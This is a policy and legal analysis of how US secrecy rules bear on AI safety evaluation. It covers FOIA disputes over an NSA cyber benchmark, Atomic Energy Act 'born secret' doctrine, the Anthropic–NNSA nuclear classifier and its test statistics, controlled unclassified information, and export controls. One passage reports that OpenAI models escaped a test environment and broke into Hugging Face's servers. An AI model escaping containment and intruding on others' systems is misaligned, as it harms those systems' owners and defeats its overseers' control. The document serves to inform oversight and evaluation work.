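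Exemption 4 covers confidential commercial information. Officials explained that the trusted partners come from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. A laboratory would have good reason to keep its customers' names from competitors. The explanation also suggests that an organisation may need to be a laboratory's customer to be considered for early access. The exemption wouldn't justify hiding general selection criteria, if officials have written any.

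Exemption 5 protects privileged material, including legal advice and internal deliberation. The draft order is typical of this material because it includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel about legal authority. But the government cites this draft, written nine days before Trump signed the order, as its record of the legal basis for both programmes. If the government found no later or more formal record, the public has no finished statement of that basis to read.

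The same exemption is harder to apply to the framework. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the exemption protects deliberation before a decision, but that an agency must disclose documents that state its working law. The government also claims the presidential communications privilege, which can cover finished documents. But in 2013 a federal district court ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on global development, partly because the White House had distributed it widely within the government. Protect Democracy could make a similar argument because officials have shown the framework to private companies, but only if the government's claim that the framework is classified fails.

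FOIA also requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt part. Officials said none of the 60 pages contained such a part. That claim is hard to accept for the seven-page framework, because the executive order has already made the framework's outline public, and at least some of the pages presumably repeat it. A judge can settle the point by reading the document in private. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by November 6.

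### The dispute over a secret threshold

Even if Protect Democracy wins, the benchmark and threshold will stay classified. In the Federation of American Scientists article, Liu objects that the NSA director both sets and applies the standard, and that nobody outside the process can catch errors.

The benchmark could miss a dangerous model or flag a fairly harmless one. If it mostly measures how well a model finds flaws in software, a new model that is weak at that but excellent at tricking employees into revealing passwords would fall below the threshold and escape review. If the test network lacks the monitoring that real companies use, scores will exaggerate the danger, and a fairly harmless model may spend 30 days in review. NSA staff might notice either problem, but they would be checking their own work.

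The order allows agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a laboratory may learn enough to dispute its own result. But each laboratory has a stake in that result, and may want to avoid a delay or may welcome the designation as a sign of government approval. Smaller companies told Fortune they feared such frameworks would entrench the large developers of closed models.

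Protect Democracy contrasts the government's silence with the response to an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI and two independent evaluators published detailed analyses. Evaluators working on this kind of failure can't tell whether the government's review tests for it. The comparison is persuasive, but an account of a past attack is easier to publish than the contents of a test that must work again on the next model.

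According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*, the White House's defence is that some aspects of evaluation legitimately need secrecy and that national security tests may contain classified information. There are good technical reasons for secrecy. Once benchmark questions appear online, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and a high score may then reflect memory rather than skill. A realistic cyber test may also include an unfixed vulnerability or show which foreign systems the NSA knows how to enter.

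Publishing a threshold can also encourage companies to evade it. Tech Policy Press makes this point about computing-power thresholds, which companies can stay below on paper while improving a model through later training. A developer that knew the passing score on a cyber test could similarly train a model to score just below it without making the model much safer.

These arguments are convincing for the test questions. They are weaker for the threshold, and they hardly apply to the procedure, since an attacker learns nothing useful from knowing how long a review takes or which office conducts it.

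One compromise would be to publish the threshold and keep the test methods secret. How useful this is depends on how officials word the threshold. "A score above 60% on the classified benchmark" would protect the test methods but tell the public almost nothing. A description such as "can break into a well-defended company network without human help" would let outsiders debate whether the government had set the threshold at the right level. This is feasible, since OpenAI's public Preparedness Framework already describes which kinds of cyber ability call for stricter safeguards. Such a description would also be less helpful than an exact score to a developer trying to evade the test.

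Outsiders would still have to trust that the secret tasks measured the published ability. Tech Policy Press recommends treating any threshold, public or classified, as an initial screen alongside other checks, including dangerous-capability evaluations, incident reports and attention to changes made after training. A benchmark error would then do less damage, because a model that wrongly scored below the threshold could still attract scrutiny.

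Liu proposes that a security-cleared assessor evaluate developers, with federal agencies keeping the final decision. The Pentagon would designate federally funded research and development centres for this role, which are independently managed organisations that work mainly for the government. Her candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity projects. Their agreements also restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess.

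The centres would be less independent of the government. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already pays for much of their work, so a centre might hesitate to tell an important customer that its benchmark was poor. Liu acknowledges that an extra assessor would take time and money but thinks existing contracts and facilities make this manageable. Capacity may be a bigger problem than she allows, since Faegre Drinker reports doubts about whether CERT/CC, a vulnerability-coordination team at the Software Engineering Institute, can handle the number of reports that AI tools generate.

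Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the functions they perform. This would be the easiest of her proposed changes, because a utility could learn how to qualify without seeing any test questions. For the benchmark, an assessor could publish a short statement of whether the secret tasks matched the stated threshold, along with any disagreement with the NSA. Readers would still have to rely on people with clearances, though from more than one group.

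## Nuclear risk assessments and the Atomic Energy Act

Under the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, nuclear weapons information is classified from the moment it exists. Lawyers call it "born secret". Officials don't have to decide to classify it, as they did with the NSA's cyber benchmark. If an AI model works out part of a weapon design while answering a customer, the company running the model may have classified information on its ordinary servers, even if it has no government contract and no cleared staff.

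### What counts as Restricted Data

The Act calls this information Restricted Data. The definition, which the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page reproduces, covers all information concerning:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of that material to produce energy

Information stops being Restricted Data only when the government declassifies it or removes it from the category. Without that exception, a school lesson on how a nuclear power station works would be secret. The Department of Energy and its predecessor have released most of the physics of civilian reactors, though export rules on nuclear technology can still apply to unclassified details. Whether a sentence is Restricted Data therefore depends on decades of earlier decisions, and some of the guides that record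 those decisions are themselves classified.

Unlike ordinary classified information, Restricted Data is secret even if no official has decided to classify it and the government doesn't own or control it. According to the Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* (2018), only the department's reviewers can declassify a document that contains Restricted Data. The list helps reviewers at other agencies recognise suspicious terms, but it doesn't show what is classified, so they have to send the document to the department.

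Access is also separate, and outside the Defense Department, anyone who handles Secret or Top Secret Restricted Data needs a "Q" clearance from the Energy Department. A CAISI tester with an ordinary Top Secret clearance would still need a Q clearance to check a model's answers about warhead design. In 1954 Congress relaxed this requirement for the armed forces, whose staff changed posts too often to wait for a Q clearance. It created a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is mostly about the military use of nuclear weapons and is still classified despite its name.

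The Act punishes people who communicate Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or to help a foreign country, or with "reason to believe" that someone will use it that way. Working out the data is not in itself an offence. A separate section forbids officials and contractors from knowingly passing it to an unauthorised person. The government can also ask a court to block a disclosure in advance, as it did in 1979.

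### *United States v. Progressive*

In February 1979, the managing editor of *The Progressive* sent Howard Morland's hydrogen bomb article to the Energy Department and asked officials to verify its technical accuracy. They replied that a significant portion was Secret Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine declined, and the government sued.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction, which barred publication until the court reached a final decision. He accepted that some of the material was already scattered across public sources. But he found that the article also contained vital concepts that were not public, and explained the weapon more accurately and completely than anything in print.

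He gave weight to Morland's skill in choosing and combining facts, and compared him to G. I. Taylor, the physicist who calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a magazine photograph. Taylor didn't need a leaked secret, but most readers of the magazine couldn't have done what he did.

Warren conceded that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", because the work takes a large industry and many scientists. He worried that a medium-sized country might use the article to avoid dead ends. He also reasoned that a court could later correct a wrongful restriction on the press, but could not undo a thermonuclear war that publication had helped cause.

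This comparison would justify suppressing almost anything with some small chance of contributing to a catastrophe, and Warren never estimated that chance. He also held that the expected harm would have justified an injunction even without the Act. That part of the ruling could matter for biology, where no equivalent law makes information born secret. The Federation of American Scientists had warned him that recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different sources, might one day raise the same conflict.

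The secret came out before a higher court could rule. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn, identifying published sources that revealed it. The Energy Department classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then described the secret in a letter to Senator Charles Percy, and another newspaper published that letter. *The Progressive* had meanwhile asked Warren to lift the injunction. His written response was classified, and the defendants weren't allowed to read it.

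The government abandoned the case, and Morland's article appeared in November 1979. The encyclopedia reports that the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit vacated the injunction, but the court's decision, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), consists of a single word, "DISMISSED". Either way, the court left open whether the Constitution allows the government to classify what private people work out for themselves. Warren's ruling is still the obvious place for a judge to start, but a preliminary decision by one district court doesn't bind any other.

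### Does the Act cover what a model writes?

A language model combines scattered public facts much as Morland did, but faster. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model may be communicating Restricted Data if its answer contains instructions for building a nuclear weapon, and they see a "high chance" of liability even if every fact it used was public. They add that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine a suspect model's outputs.

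On this argument, an open model's weights might themselves be born secret if people can extract secret information from them, because users can remove the model's safeguards. With a closed model, the company can filter what users are told, so perhaps only the outputs would be secret.

The developer's state of mind also matters. Zhang and Henderson read Warren as having inferred "reason to believe" largely from the danger of the material, with little inquiry into the editors' intent. A developer that has publicly warned about nuclear risks from its models would then struggle to claim ignorance. If they're right, the law unfortunately puts a company that tests for the danger and reports it at greater legal risk than one that never looks.

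"High chance" seems too strong, though. The Energy Department told *The Progressive*'s editors before publication that specific passages were secret. A developer usually learns what its model told a particular user only afterwards, if at all, and a developer that has received only a general warning about future models doesn't know that a particular answer contains Restricted Data. Warren could also read the article he was restraining, but a judge can't read answers that a model hasn't written yet, so an order would have to cover the whole model or require some kind of filter.

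The claim about weights is the most speculative. Nobody can pick out which of a model's billions of learned numbers contain a weapon design. A court that treated the whole file as classified would restrict a general-purpose program because of a tiny part of what it can do, and thousands of people might already have copies. The court would also face the constitutional question from 1979 again, this time about text that a person didn't write.

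Zhang and Henderson question whether information control is the right tool. They cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources in 1976, and whose work they say the government classified. Phillips thought his design showed the need for stronger safeguards on plutonium. If a chatbot can soon produce such a design, safeguarding plutonium will matter more than restricting design information.

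They still want the government to publish thresholds for when a model raises nuclear secrecy questions, and to give small developers a standard way to request an assessment. A large company can talk privately with officials, but a three-person team releasing an open model probably can't arrange that. They also warn that the Act may override state AI laws on nuclear information. That would affect only the nuclear part of such a law, since the Act doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons.

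Congress could avoid some of these puzzles by writing a new statute. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal study of ways to restrict dangerous AI, treats the Atomic Energy Act as an administrative precedent for classifying AI research. The Act shows that Congress can put an agency in charge of a whole field of knowledge. It is weaker evidence that courts would accept such a law applied to private researchers, because the *Progressive* case ended early.

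### Why an outsider can't mark the answers

Suppose a university researcher asks a model about a weapon component and receives a page of fluent technical text, which might be correct or might be nonsense that resembles physics. A weapons designer at a national laboratory could probably tell which quickly, but couldn't lawfully explain the answer to someone without clearance. Energy Department rules also prohibit cleared people from confirming the accuracy of classified information that appears in public.

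Morland's editors ran into this problem when they asked for a fact-check and received a classification decision. The decision suggested that the design was at least partly right, since officials would have had little reason to object to one that was hopelessly wrong. To avoid such hints, officials have to refuse comment on wrong answers as well as right ones.

The same problem affects any test with right and wrong answers. If the correct answers are Restricted Data, only cleared people can write the answer key or use it to score a model. OpenAI acknowledged this limit in the system card (a safety report) for its o1 model. The company believed that o1, with its safeguards in place, couldn't meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon. But OpenAI had used no classified information or Restricted Data, so it couldn't properly assess certain steps in weapons development,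 and it thought a comprehensive evaluation would need the Energy Department's involvement. Its conclusion therefore applies mainly to the unclassified part of the problem, where a model can add the least to what published sources already provide.

### The Anthropic and NNSA assessments

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile, has experts who can assess a model's answers. In April 2024 they began red-teaming Anthropic's models, trying to draw dangerous material out of them. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that the work started with Claude 3 Sonnet and continued with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment, but didn't disclose the findings.

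After about a year, Anthropic and NNSA started to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and benign. According to Anthropic, NNSA supplied a list of nuclear risk indicators that distinguish conversations about weapons development from ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on artificial prompts based on examples from NNSA. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 test prompts.

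Artificial prompts suited both sides, because NNSA couldn't reveal its secrets and Anthropic didn't want to hand over its users' conversations.

| What moved | Direction | Level of control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models | Anthropic to NNSA | Company property, placed in a Top Secret environment |
| Detailed red-team findings | Mostly stayed with NNSA, as far as outsiders can tell | Undisclosed, and at least partly classified in all likelihood |
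| Risk indicators and example prompts | NNSA to Anthropic | A level at which Anthropic's team could receive the list; the company doesn't name it |
| Test prompts and classifier scores | Anthropic to NNSA | Shared privately |
| Corrections and confirmed labels | NNSA to Anthropic | Shared privately |
| Real user conversations | Stayed with Anthropic | Company privacy rules |
| Summary percentages | Anthropic to the public | Open |

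The indicator list let a company use the results of secret work without seeing all of that work. If the list is unclassified, the rules for controlled unclassified information would be a natural way to protect it. Anthropic's wording doesn't rule out a classified list that only cleared employees could read. Anthropic hoped other companies would copy the classifier, which would be harder if the list were classified. It planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, but that might not include the list.

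### What the percentages show

In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and flagged no benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that the classifier labeled the remaining 5.2% of harmful conversations as benign.

The published figures also imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. Every mistake was a missed harmful prompt, so the miss rate on harmful prompts (0.052) multiplied by their share of the set must equal the overall error rate (0.038). In a set of 300 prompts, about 220 would have been harmful and 80 benign, and the classifier would have missed about 11.

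Eighty benign prompts are too few to establish a very low rate of false alarms. Even with none in 80, the true rate could be almost 4% at the usual 95% confidence level. A rate of just 1% would cause trouble in ordinary use, where harmful conversations are rare. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, then out of 100,000 the classifier would correctly flag about 95 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so fewer than one flag in ten would be right.

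The classifier raised false alarms once Anthropic ran it on a percentage of real traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which reviews groups of flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic says it performed well in real use but gives no detection rate, which would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how many harmful conversations it missed.

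Anthropic refined the classifier in response to NNSA's feedback and then tested it again, but doesn't say whether the prompts behind the final percentages had also been used in the refinement. If any were used in both, the classifier probably performs worse than the percentages suggest.

Outsiders can check little beyond the arithmetic because they don't have the indicators, the prompts or the classifier. Ordinary users can't reliably probe the classifier either, because a question that gets a normal answer may never have gone through it. NNSA's involvement adds some credibility, since the agency knows the subject and doesn't sell Claude. But NNSA helped build the tool it was checking, and the detailed public results come from Anthropic.

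Some of this secrecy is unnecessary. Anthropic could publish the exact number of harmful and benign prompts, and state whether it kept the final test set separate, without helping anyone build a nuclear weapon. It could also let outside researchers measure false alarms on ordinary questions about reactors, medicine and arms control, which would require no Restricted Data. Only measuring the detection rate for the most sensitive questions depends on cleared reviewers.

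Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists supported the partnership but worried about how much trust it places in the people who decide what the classifier should catch. Digi24's *Guvernul SUA se teme că AI-ul ar putea crea o armă nucleară*, a Romanian news report, quotes both him and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who asked whether largely unregulated companies should have access to such sensitive information. Because NNSA chose what to pass on, the indicator list partly addresses Khlaaf's concern. It doesn't address Stephenson's, and may make it worse if Anthropic had to accept the indicators without seeing the evidence behind them.

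### Other developers and developments in 2026

No other developer seems to have published a comparable account of testing its models for nuclear risks with NNSA. Fox Business' *OpenAI announces US National Laboratories partnership* quotes OpenAI as expecting the partnership to lead to wider safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. NNSA has also announced the deployment of frontier models on Los Alamos National Laboratory's Venado supercomputer, under a partnership with OpenAI that serves all three NNSA weapons laboratories. In that project, scientists use the models for their own work rather than to assess what an outsider could do with them.

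Anthropic's arrangement became a political problem in early 2026. On February 27 the administration ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or for weapons that operate without human involvement. A week later, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quoted an agency spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology.

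That presumably included the nuclear testing, since it involved running Claude on government systems. There seems to be no public account of what the review decided. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House later led an effort to repair relations with Anthropic, before the June dispute that took two of the company's models offline. If such a dispute ends the testing, an uncleared laboratory can't replace NNSA because it can't obtain the answer key.

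On June 30, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud computing environment for Secret Restricted Data, developed with Amazon Web Services. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that it is the first cloud authorised across the agency for this type of data. NNSA intends it for weapons work and for the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme of AI for science, and hasn't presented it as a testing facility. Evaluators could still use it to run a commercial model beside a classified answer key without first building a separate computer system.

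## Controlled unclassified information

NNSA's nuclear indicator list may be controlled unclassified information (CUI). An AI evaluator without a security clearance can become subject to CUI rules by signing a federal contract.

### Why the category exists

Before 2010, federal agencies invented their own labels, such as "for official use only", for sensitive unclassified documents. The Center for Effective Government's *New Executive Order Reforms Controlled Unclassified Information* cites a 2009 count of more than 100 such labels, many without a clear public definition. Agencies often kept their labeling policies from the public, so someone who received a labeled document couldn't always find out what the label required.

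President Obama signed Executive Order 13556 in November 2010 to replace these labels with a single system. In the order (Federal Register, 2010), he complained of an "inefficient, confusing patchwork" that left some documents poorly protected and others needlessly restricted. He put the National Archives in charge and told agencies not to designate information as CUI if they had significant doubt about it. Aftergood (2010), in *A New Policy on Controlled Unclassified Info*, noted that agencies would now need outside approval for their labels. This check is limited, because the Archives can't refuse a category for information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy protects.

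Agencies have been slow to change. The implementing rule came out in 2016, and UCOR, an Energy Department contractor, set September 1, 2026, as the date it would stop using the label "Official Use Only".

### How the rule works

The implementing rule, 32 CFR part 2002, requires the Archives to keep a public registry of categories with the legal basis for each, and agencies can use only the categories in it. The legal basis must be specific, such as a statute that lets an agency withhold a certain kind of record. An agency head's general power to assess risks isn't enough. An agency that pays for a biology evaluation therefore can't mark a laboratory protocol as CUI merely because its staff think the protocol is dangerous.

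Most categories are "CUI Basic", which means the underlying law calls for protection without specifying how, so the rule's standard controls apply. In a "CUI Specified" category, the law sets at least some of its own handling requirements, which can be stricter than the standard controls or just different.

Each page that contains CUI must carry a banner, and the document must name the agency that designated the information. The rule encourages agencies to mark individual paragraphs but requires this only when the document also contains classified information. A 60-page evaluation report could therefore carry the banner because of one table without identifying the table. Information that qualifies as CUI needs protection even if nobody has marked it.

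Anyone with a lawful government purpose can receive CUI unless the designating agency applies a limit from an approved list, such as one that excludes foreign nationals. A contractor can't add such a limit without the agency's permission. Agencies don't need to sign a handling agreement before giving CUI to Congress, the courts or the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

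Agencies should remove the controls as soon as practicable once the information no longer needs them. Where feasible, they must state in advance a date or event that will end the controls, and any holder must be able to verify the event. For a report on a software flaw, the event could be the release of the vendor's fix. Removing the controls doesn't authorise publication, which needs a separate decision.

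### The government connection

A company's test of its own model isn't CUI, however alarming the result, but it would be if an agency had commissioned it and a registry category covered the contents. A company's own report can also contain CUI if it includes an agency's controlled material, even in paraphrase, because the rule treats restating controlled information in a new document as re-use.

The CUI rule binds private organizations only through contracts, grants and other agreements. If an agency needs to share CUI but can't get a formal agreement, it must tell the recipient that the government "strongly encourages" protecting the information. A developer that received a list of warning signs without an agreement might have no enforceable duty under the rule to protect it, though another law could apply.

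### What a contractor must do

When a contractor keeps CUI on its own computers, the agency normally has to base its security requirements on Special Publication 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Pentagon uses the second revision, whose 110 requirements include controlling who can log in, monitoring systems and preparing for security incidents. If the contractor runs a system on the agency's behalf, such as a testing platform for government staff, it counts as a federal system under the rule, and the agency can require more security.

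The Pentagon checks compliance through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it established in 2020, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). CMMC's levels depend on the information a contractor handles, while its phases are steps in the Pentagon's rollout, according to the National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2*. Level 1 covers non-public contract information, Level 2 covers CUI, and Level 3 adds an assessment by the Pentagon's own specialists.

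Phase 1 began in November 2025 and relies mainly on self-assessment. For Level 2, a contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most unmet requirements, so a score can fall well below zero. Phase 2 would have made many contractors hire an outside assessor from November 10, 2026, but the Pentagon suspended it on July 13. During the suspension, officials can require only self-assessments in new contracts, although the government still carries out some assessments.

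The suspension removed the outside assessor but left the 110 requirements in place. Contractors must also report a cyber incident within 72 hours, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026). A contractor that knowingly reports a false score could be sued under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money it paid because of fraud. Mondaq's *Department Of War Immediately Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026) reports that the Justice Department already uses the Act in cybersecurity cases.

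Defense contracts also require any cloud provider that stores or processes CUI for the contractor to meet a federal security baseline or its equivalent. An evaluator who pasted an agency's controlled indicators into an ordinary chatbot account would probably breach the contract, even if only to test that chatbot. In March, ISOO (2026), which oversees both CUI and classification, issued guidance on using CUI and classified information with AI.

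Cost estimates for a small organisation vary widely, partly because they measure different things:

- The Small Business Administration cited compliance costs approaching $600,000 for an individual business, in a statement supporting the suspension.
- The Pentagon's 2024 rule put a small firm's outside Level 2 assessment at about $105,000 over three years. It left out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, because earlier contracts already demanded that.
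- Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company called SmartCert, told a House subcommittee on November 18 that he had received a quote of just under $200,000. It covered preparation, the assessor and any fixes needed to pass.

Lattie's quote is probably the most useful guide for a small AI evaluation group, though it is only one quote. A self-assessment would avoid the assessor's fee, but the group would still have to pay to secure its computers.

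A group working as a subcontractor may have to hire an assessor anyway, because the lead contractor can insist on one. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey in which only 23.3% of lead contractors were relaxing this demand. The survey came from Redspin, which employs certified assessors and so has a stake in the programme.

CMMC is a Pentagon certification programme, so a CAISI contract involving CUI would normally require the NIST standard but not CMMC certification. University laboratories are subject to CMMC when they take defence contracts. *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) reports that EDUCAUSE, an association of university technology staff, asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the Pentagon's compliance experts.

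### AI safety material that can fall here

The registry has no category for AI safety, so each kind of material has to fit a category that officials created for something else.

| Material | How it could become CUI | Documented or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator list that an agency gives a developer | The agency designates it under an existing category | Inferred; the marking on NNSA's list is not public |
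| Evaluation report written under contract | The contents fit a category, such as proprietary business information | Inferred from the rule's definition |
| Report of an unpatched vulnerability | The government receives or commissions it | The registry has a category for vulnerabilities in information systems; its use for flaws in AI models is inferred |
| Unclassified controlled nuclear information | A section of the Atomic Energy Act protects it | Documented in the Act and the registry; its use for AI test results is inferred |

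The contract report is the most uncertain of these. Suppose CAISI pays a nonprofit to measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests. The overall refusal rate may not fit any category, but an appendix describing the developer's filters could be proprietary. The agency should then control only the appendix.

A company that reports a vulnerability to the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse can still warn its customers about it, because only the government's copy of the report can be CUI.

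Unclassified controlled nuclear information covers only certain details of facility design, the security measures that protect nuclear sites and materials, and some weapons information that the government has declassified. If NNSA tested whether a model could plan a theft from one of its plants, a transcript describing the real guards and alarms could qualify. Unlike Restricted Data, this category applies only to government information, so a company's guesswork about the same plant would not be covered.

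### CUI and requests under FOIA

A CUI marking isn't a FOIA exemption, so an official who wants to withhold a marked evaluation report has to find an exemption that fits its contents. Exemption 4 might cover a developer's trade secrets, and Exemption 3 could cover controlled nuclear information because a statute protects it. Exemption 1 doesn't apply to unclassified material.

Some hazardous material may fit no exemption from the Freedom of Information Act. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a resident of the Puget Sound area asked for maps showing how far an explosion at a nearby naval weapons depot could reach. The Navy relied on Exemption 2, which covers internal personnel rules, and argued that releasing the maps would endanger the base. The Supreme Court ruled that the exemption covers only matters such as hiring and pay, so it did not apply to the maps. The Court suggested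 that the government could classify such material, try another exemption or ask Congress for help.

An agency could face the same difficulty with an unclassified transcript in which a model explains how to sabotage a water plant. If no statute or other exemption covers the transcript, the agency must either release it or classify it. Executive Order 13526 allows classification even after someone has requested the document. Strict disclosure rules for CUI may therefore lead agencies to classify some hazardous results, which would give outside researchers even less access to them.

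Under the rule, an agency that releases CUI to one requester under FOIA may still have to control its own copy, unless it treats the disclosure as a public release. But the requester is free to publish the document.

### Does the label spread because marking is free?

Critics argue that officials overuse the CUI label because marking a document takes them almost no effort, while the contractor pays to protect it. An official who leaves a sensitive page unmarked may be blamed if it leaks, whereas few people notice a needless marking. These incentives would explain the overuse even if every official acts in good faith.

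SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses to its review, and that inconsistent CUI marking was among the industry's concerns. According to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, witnesses at the November hearing said that unclear markings can lead companies to secure a whole package of data when only a small part needs it. Lattie added that the Pentagon's own task force considered clearer marking the best way to reduce the number of companies that bear these costs.

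This is good evidence that the markings cause trouble, but it doesn't establish how many are wrong. The witnesses pay for compliance and would benefit from fewer markings. "Inconsistent" can also mean that officials failed to mark information they should have, in which case better marking would bring some companies under the rules for the first time.

Defenders of the CUI system can point out that the rule already forbids overmarking. It treats a wrong designation as misuse and prohibits marking information to hide negligence or avoid embarrassment. People who lawfully hold CUI can challenge a marking, anonymously if they wish, and appeal to ISOO. Defenders can also cite ISOO's (2026) guidance of September 2, which justified consistent protection by pointing to more sophisticated cyberattacks and foreign intelligence collection.

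These safeguards are weaker in practice than on paper. The rule creates no penalty of its own for overmarking, and the controls stay in place while a challenge is pending. A small evaluator may not want to annoy the agency that renews its contract, and anonymity gives little protection if only three people have the document. People who don't hold the document can't use the challenge procedure, though they can still request the document under FOIA.

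ISOO's September guidance could help more. Clark Hill's *New ISOO Guidance Requires Clearer Contract Direction on CUI* (2026) reports that every contract requiring access to CUI must now include specific instructions on marking and safeguarding it. An agency official therefore has to think about what needs protection before the contractor starts spending money. The instructions will do little good if they just tell the contractor to treat everything as CUI.

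Precise marking has limits. Allison Giddens, who co-owns a machining company in Georgia, told the subcommittee that her suppliers need engineering drawings she can't redact without removing critical manufacturing details. An AI evaluation transcript can have the same problem, because a reader may need the dangerous answer to judge whether the evaluator scored it correctly.

Lattie and another witness proposed secure online workspaces where suppliers could use sensitive files without building their own systems to store them. Such workspaces would suit small AI evaluators, who could check a transcript against an agency's indicators without first spending $200,000. But the agency would control the workspace and could shut out an evaluator whose conclusions it disliked.

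## Export controls on technical data and models

The rules on controlled unclassified information bind private evaluators only through an agreement with the government, but export controls apply regardless. A researcher with private funding and no government contacts can violate them by explaining a result to a colleague in the same office. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two commercial AI models, including foreign employees of the company that made the models.

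### Three sets of rules

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civil and dual-use items. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and other items on the US Munitions List. A third rule, 10 CFR part 810, covers unclassified nuclear technology and help with foreign nuclear programmes. All three apply to information as well as goods.

| | EAR | ITAR | Part 810 |
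|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it? | Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | State Department | Energy Department, through NNSA |
| What information does it cover? | Technology for developing, producing or using civil and dual-use items | Technical data for items on the Munitions List | Technology for reactors, uranium enrichment, reprocessing and related activities |
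| What might an AI evaluation produce? | A method for growing a listed pathogen | Design details of a missile guidance system | Instructions for running enrichment centrifuges |
| Whose research is exempt? | Anyone's, if it is open | Only that of accredited US universities, if it is open | Anyone's, if researchers ordinarily publish such results |

Much of the information under the EAR needs no licence for most destinations. Whether a licence is needed depends on what the information is, who will receive it, where and for what purpose. The Commerce Department gives each sensitive item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which exporters use to check which destinations require a licence.

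### How a conversation becomes an export

Sending controlled technology abroad is an export, whether by email or on a laptop in someone's luggage. Releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export to that person's country. A release can happen in speech, in writing or when someone inspects an object that reveals the technology. For example, describing a controlled production process to an Indian colleague in Boston is legally much like sending it to India.

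US citizens, permanent residents and people with refugee or asylum status are not foreign persons. For everyone else, the Commerce Department looks at the most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so it treats an Iranian-born researcher who has become Canadian as Canadian. Under ITAR, the State Department counts every citizenship a person holds or has ever held, so it treats the same researcher as Iranian as well.

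Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 Commerce rule under which "potential access" to technology, such as having permission to open a file without reading it, is not a release because it reveals nothing. A cautious laboratory will still restrict access to the file, since it might otherwise have to prove that nobody opened it.

A model's answer can also contain controlled technology. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* warns that a chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber evaluation could release such information to whoever runs it. Evaluators deliberately seek dangerous answers and can't classify an answer before they see it. It is also unclear who the exporter would be. If a French evaluator at a US company types the question, the exporter could be the model's developer or the employer who assigned the work.

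### What researchers may share freely

None of the three regimes controls published information. Under the EAR, information counts as published once anyone can get it and pass it on without restriction, for instance from a library or an open website. A draft sent to a journal's reviewers also counts if its authors intend to make it public on acceptance.

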